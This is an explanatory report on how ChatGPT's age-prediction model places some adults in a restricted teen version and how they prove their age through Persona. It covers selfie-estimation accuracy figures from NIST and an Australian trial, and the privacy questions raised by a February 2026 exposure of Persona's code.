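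## Adults classified as minors, and how they prove their age

OpenAI has not published how often its age model classifies adults as minors. Adults were reporting such mistakes before the official launch in January 2026. They can correct the mistake by sending a selfie to Persona, but this check is least reliable for people aged 18 to 20, who are probably also the adults the model misclassifies most often.

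### What adults have reported

Reports go back to OpenAI's tests in autumn 2025. That November, the technology site PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that OpenAI was emailing ChatGPT users it suspected of being under 18 and moving their accounts to a restricted version. Adults could remove the restrictions by uploading a government ID and taking a selfie.

After the January rollout, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that "more than a few" adult subscribers had ended up in teen mode, and that the problem had persisted since tests began a couple of months earlier. It suggested that new accounts, late-night use and topics that interest teenagers could all trigger the restrictions, even for people who had long paid for the expensive Pro plan.

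Those triggers are the reporter's inference. None of the users TechRadar quotes says what triggered the model, and they probably can't find out, since OpenAI doesn't promise to give a reason when it moves an account. The quoted users object to the remedy. One called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another planned to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

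### Why complaints don't give an error rate

The error rate among adults is the share of all adults whom the model misclassifies as minors. Complaints are a poor guide to how many adults are misclassified. Some may never notice, those who verify their age quickly have little reason to complain, and some of the people who do complain may be minors.

The number of complaints doesn't show whether the problem is negligible or enormous unless we know what share of misclassified adults complain. For example, 5,000 complaints would mean 50,000 misclassified adults if one in ten complains, but 50 million if only one in 10,000 does.

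OpenAI knows how many accounts the model has moved into the teen version and how many of their holders have then verified as adults. The second number would be a minimum for misclassified adults, because not everyone verifies. OpenAI has published neither number, and its help page says only that age prediction "is not perfect". The reported error rate of about 10% may describe minors alone, so it doesn't establish how often the model misclassifies adults.

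### Why a small error rate matters

This table is for a hypothetical service with 1 billion users, 100 million of them minors. The service identifies 88% of the minors, a figure based on the reported 12% missed. The adult error rates are assumptions.

| Assumed error rate among adults | Adults restricted | Minors restricted | Minors' share of restricted accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 million | 88 million | 99% |
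| 1% | 9 million | 88 million | 91% |
| 5% | 45 million | 88 million | 66% |
| 10% | 90 million | 88 million | 49% |

If the system misclassifies 1% of adults as minors, it restricts 9 million adults, but a restricted account still very probably belongs to a minor. If it misclassifies 10%, it restricts 90 million adults, and slightly more than half of the restricted accounts belong to adults, even though the system classifies about 90% of adults and 88% of minors correctly.

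The table makes the model look more accurate than it is, because it also counts minors who gave their real age at sign-up. If half of all minors gave their real age, the model would catch 44 million of the other 50 million. Minors would then hold 83% of the accounts that the model itself restricted if it misclassified 1% of adults, but only 33% if it misclassified 10%. The rest would belong to adults, who would be told that they might be under 18.

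The model would also misclassify young adults more often than older ones. If 100 million of the adults are 18 to 20, an overall adult error rate of 1% could mean that the model misclassifies 8% of that group, or 8 million people, and about one in 800 older adults.

### Verification step by step

As of late November 2026, an adult in the teen version could verify their age as follows, according to OpenAI:

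1. The user opens Settings, then Account, and checks the age category under Age.
2. The user selects "Verify age", which opens Persona.
3. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country.
4. If the user supplies an ID, Persona checks the date of birth and compares the photo on the ID with the selfie.
5. Persona sends OpenAI a date of birth or an estimate of the user's age, but not the selfie or the ID.
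6. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the teen protections, which may take a short time. OpenAI no longer runs age prediction on the account.

Persona accepts documents such as passports, driver's licenses, national ID cards and residency permits, though the list varies by country. The document must show the holder's full name, date of birth and photo. Users can cover the ID number before they upload an image of the document.

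OpenAI has changed its account of what it learns from Persona. According to TechRadar's summary in early 2026, OpenAI's help site promised that Persona passed back only a yes or a no. By November, OpenAI said the information could include a date of birth, which it stores. An adult who has never given ChatGPT their real birthday may therefore reveal it by verifying.

The deletion promise has changed too. PiunikaWeb reported in 2025 that deletion would be immediate, but Persona now has up to seven days after verification to delete the selfie or ID. That limit doesn't cover the date of birth OpenAI receives, which falls under OpenAI's general privacy policy.

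### From "always" to "varies by account"

In January, OpenAI promised that users wrongly placed in the teen version "will always have a fast, simple way to confirm their age". The November help page opens with a warning that the availability of age verification "varies by account".

A fault in the mobile apps displayed the "Verify age" button to people whose accounts were not eligible. To check whether they were eligible, OpenAI advised users to sign in through a web browser and open the verification page there. If Persona's process started, the account was eligible.

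The January promise still holds only for adults whom an updated prediction moved out of the adult version. They can verify their age "at any time." Everyone else has to check whether the option is available. That includes adults who mistyped their birth year at sign-up, and it might include some whom the model placed in the teen version before they had ever used the adult one. The January promise would cover this last group, because the model misclassified them.

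OpenAI doesn't explain what makes an account ineligible. On its separate page for people turning 18, OpenAI tells users who can't yet move to an adult account automatically that they can still verify "at any time", without mentioning eligibility.

OpenAI also has a stricter process, in which some users may see a notice that requires them to verify their age, possibly by a deadline. On its help page, OpenAI tells these users to follow the instructions but doesn't explain who gets the notice or what happens when the deadline passes.

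### How well software estimates age from a face

When Persona has only a selfie, it has to estimate the user's age from their face. The best public tests of this technology come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs companies' algorithms on photos of people whose ages it knows.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, updated to August 2025) reports the results. The evaluation used around eleven million photos from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. Its main measure is the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which an estimate is too high or too low. For people aged 18 to 24, the best algorithm on each set of photos had an error of 1.9 to 2.6 years, while the worst result was 10.5 years.

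Newer results are slightly better. In January 2026, Biometric Update reported an error of 1.71 years for an algorithm from Yoti, a British age-assurance company. But that figure covers only white men aged 18 to 30, and Yoti's own chief executive singled it out. He argued that the police photos in the test were the closest NIST has to phone selfies.

An age estimate that is two years too low can make a 19-year-old fail an over-18 check, but it wouldn't change the result for a 40-year-old.

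The estimate also depends on the picture. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by Noah Kalina, an artist who photographs himself every day. The estimates changed by about one to three years on average from one picture to the next, depending on the algorithm. In a video of another man, the estimates varied more when he smiled, frowned or talked, and they tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses. An adult who fails a selfie check might therefore pass on a second try.

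### Why young adults fail selfie checks

Companies often deal with this uncertainty by requiring an estimated age well above the legal limit. Shops do the same when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID before selling them alcohol. Hanaoka and colleagues tested several such thresholds for a legal limit of 18. These are the results for one of the most accurate algorithms, from the company Regula, on photos taken in immigration offices:

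| Estimated age required | Minors wrongly accepted | Adults sent to another check |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.1% | 6.9% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 25.5% |

The adult column covers ages 18 to 71 and gives each age equal weight, so it doesn't show how the youngest adults fare. At a threshold of 25, the same algorithm judged only 4% of 18-year-olds and 12% of 20-year-olds to be old enough. The rest would have needed another way to prove their age, such as ID. A strict threshold works well for most adults because they are much older than that.

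Men may fail age-estimation checks more often than women. In results NIST published in May 2026, Entrust's algorithm wrongly put 6% of women and 12.8% of men below the required age, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. These were the lowest and second-lowest such rates the evaluation had recorded.

### How Persona's estimator did

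Persona says NIST has evaluated its technology, but NIST's results up to August 2025 don't list an algorithm under Persona's name. The Australian government's Age Assurance Technology Trial, which tested Persona's software on photos of people of known ages, is a better guide to what ChatGPT users face. The trial's *Age Estimation Test Report* (2025) gives the results by age, with an estimate of 18 being enough to pass.

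| True age | Photos | Judged to be 18 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 72 | 10% |
| 16 | 135 | 34% |
| 17 | 167 | 53% |
| 18 | 360 | 74% |
| 19 | 353 | 63% |
| 20 | 204 | 75% |
| 21 | 48 | 96% |
| 25 and over | 121 | 100% |

The software turned away three in ten of the adults aged 18 to 20 and nobody aged 25 or over. Oddly, it turned away 19-year-olds more often than 18-year-olds, which may be due to the sample. The evaluators concluded that many people of these ages would have to verify their age another way.

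More than half of the 17-year-olds passed. If ChatGPT used the same setting, a 17-year-old correctly classified as a minor would have about an even chance of reversing that classification with one selfie. OpenAI would then stop running age prediction on the account, so the model would not flag the user again.

A buffer would reduce that risk. Persona generally recommends 2.5 to 3 years, so a user would need an estimated age of about 21 to prove they are 18. Most 18-year-olds would probably then fail. At a threshold of 25, only about 2% of people aged 18 to 20 pass, according to Persona's figures. OpenAI hasn't said which threshold it uses, so it is unknown whether its selfie check errs mainly by passing 17-year-olds or by rejecting 18-year-olds.

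The Australian results also differed by skin tone. The software wrongly rejected 28% of the adults with the lightest skin and 10% of those with the darkest. It wrongly accepted 14% of the minors with the lightest skin and 23% of those with the darkest. It apparently tended to judge darker-skinned people to be older. The darkest group contained only 206 photos, so its percentages are less certain than the others.

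Averages can also conceal extraordinary mistakes. Persona reports that in the same trial its software estimated one 15-year-old Indigenous participant to be 62.

The trial ran from April to June 2025, and Persona may have improved its software since. But if the age model misclassifies an adult student because they write like a 17-year-old, the student may still look young enough to fail the selfie check.

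### Who has no way through

An ID solves the problem for young adults who own one. OpenAI doesn't say what happens when a selfie fails, but an ID is the obvious next step, and the help page offers it to people who can't take a selfie at all. Some adults would still be stuck:

- An 18-year-old who looks young and has no passport, driver's license or other accepted document can't use either method.
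- An adult in Italy who can't take a selfie may be unable to verify even with an ID, because Persona may ask for both.
- An adult whose account is not eligible never gets as far as Persona.
- Users in Ukraine appeared to be getting blocked in February 2026, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), although the country was under no active sanctions. Researchers had asked Persona to explain this.

The same restrictions apply to adults who can verify their age but don't want to. They could open a new account, which would probably start in the adult version if they stated an adult age, but they would lose their history and might be classified as minors again.

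For subscribers, there is the added annoyance of paying for a version they didn't choose.

### The privacy objection to Persona

An adult whom OpenAI misclassifies as a minor has to give another company, Persona, a picture of their face, a government document or both to correct the mistake. People who have never been misclassified don't have to provide anything. TechRadar reported that some users suspect OpenAI is preparing to demand ID from everyone, or that someone will train AI on their pictures. Persona says it never trains its age estimator on images from its customers' users.

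Estimating age from a selfie is less intrusive than matching the selfie to an ID. Hanaoka and colleagues point out that age estimation analyses a single face and that the software can then delete the photo. Matching uses face recognition to decide whether two pictures show the same person, and the ID also reveals the user's name. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, said in 2025 that age assurance must be "the least intrusive possible", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*. By that standard a selfie alone is preferable, but it can wrongly classify young adults as minors.

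Another risk of appeals is that they collect sensitive documents in one place. At Discord, a customer service contractor exposed users' age-appeal cases, according to Biometric Update. The company that did Discord's age checks was not responsible.

### The February 2026 findings

In February 2026, security researchers found code for Persona's website interface on a server authorised for US government use. Anyone on the internet could read its 2,456 files. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* reports that the software could perform 269 different checks, far more than an age check needs. The Rage, a publication that covers financial surveillance, reported that the software compared users' selfies with photos on watchlists. Gioino (2026) also describes facial comparison with watchlists, and says the software screened people against lists of politically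 exposed persons, whose public positions put them at greater risk of bribery.

The researchers found web addresses beginning with "openai-watchlistdb", according to Dataconomy. The name suggests a watchlist database set up for OpenAI.

Persona replied that the domain with the exposed code had never had federal customers and contained "zero customer data". The code has since been removed. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, confirmed that the company had no government contracts at the time, according to Ars Technica's *Fury over Discord’s age checks explodes after shady Persona test in UK*. Persona also said it doesn't share its customers' data outside the agreed scope, according to a paraphrase posted on X that Dataconomy reproduced.

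The exposed files are good evidence of what Persona's software can do, but much weaker evidence of what happens to a ChatGPT user's selfie. Persona sells identity checks to banks as well as age checks to apps, and banks have ordinary reasons to screen customers against watchlists. OpenAI might also screen some people for reasons unrelated to age. But the address with OpenAI's name in it deserves an explanation, and the help page on age verification doesn't mention watchlists. A clear statement that age checks never involve watchlists would settle the matter better than Persona's general assurances.

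The researchers also asked how long Persona keeps biometric data, such as measurements of a user's face. PiunikaWeb reported that OpenAI's policy stated one year, while the code set a maximum of three. The Age Assurance Technology Trial found that each of Persona's customers can set its own retention period, so three years may just be the longest period the software allows. The one-year policy is harder to reconcile with the seven days OpenAI now promises, unless it applied to a different kind of check or OpenAI has since shortened the period. Song agreed to answer 18 written questions from the researchers, including one about the mismatch between the policy and the code.

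Discord tried Persona on a small number of British users for less than a month, and later said that Persona was no longer an active vendor, according to Biometric Update. OpenAI stayed with Persona, and its November help page lists no other company that adults could use.
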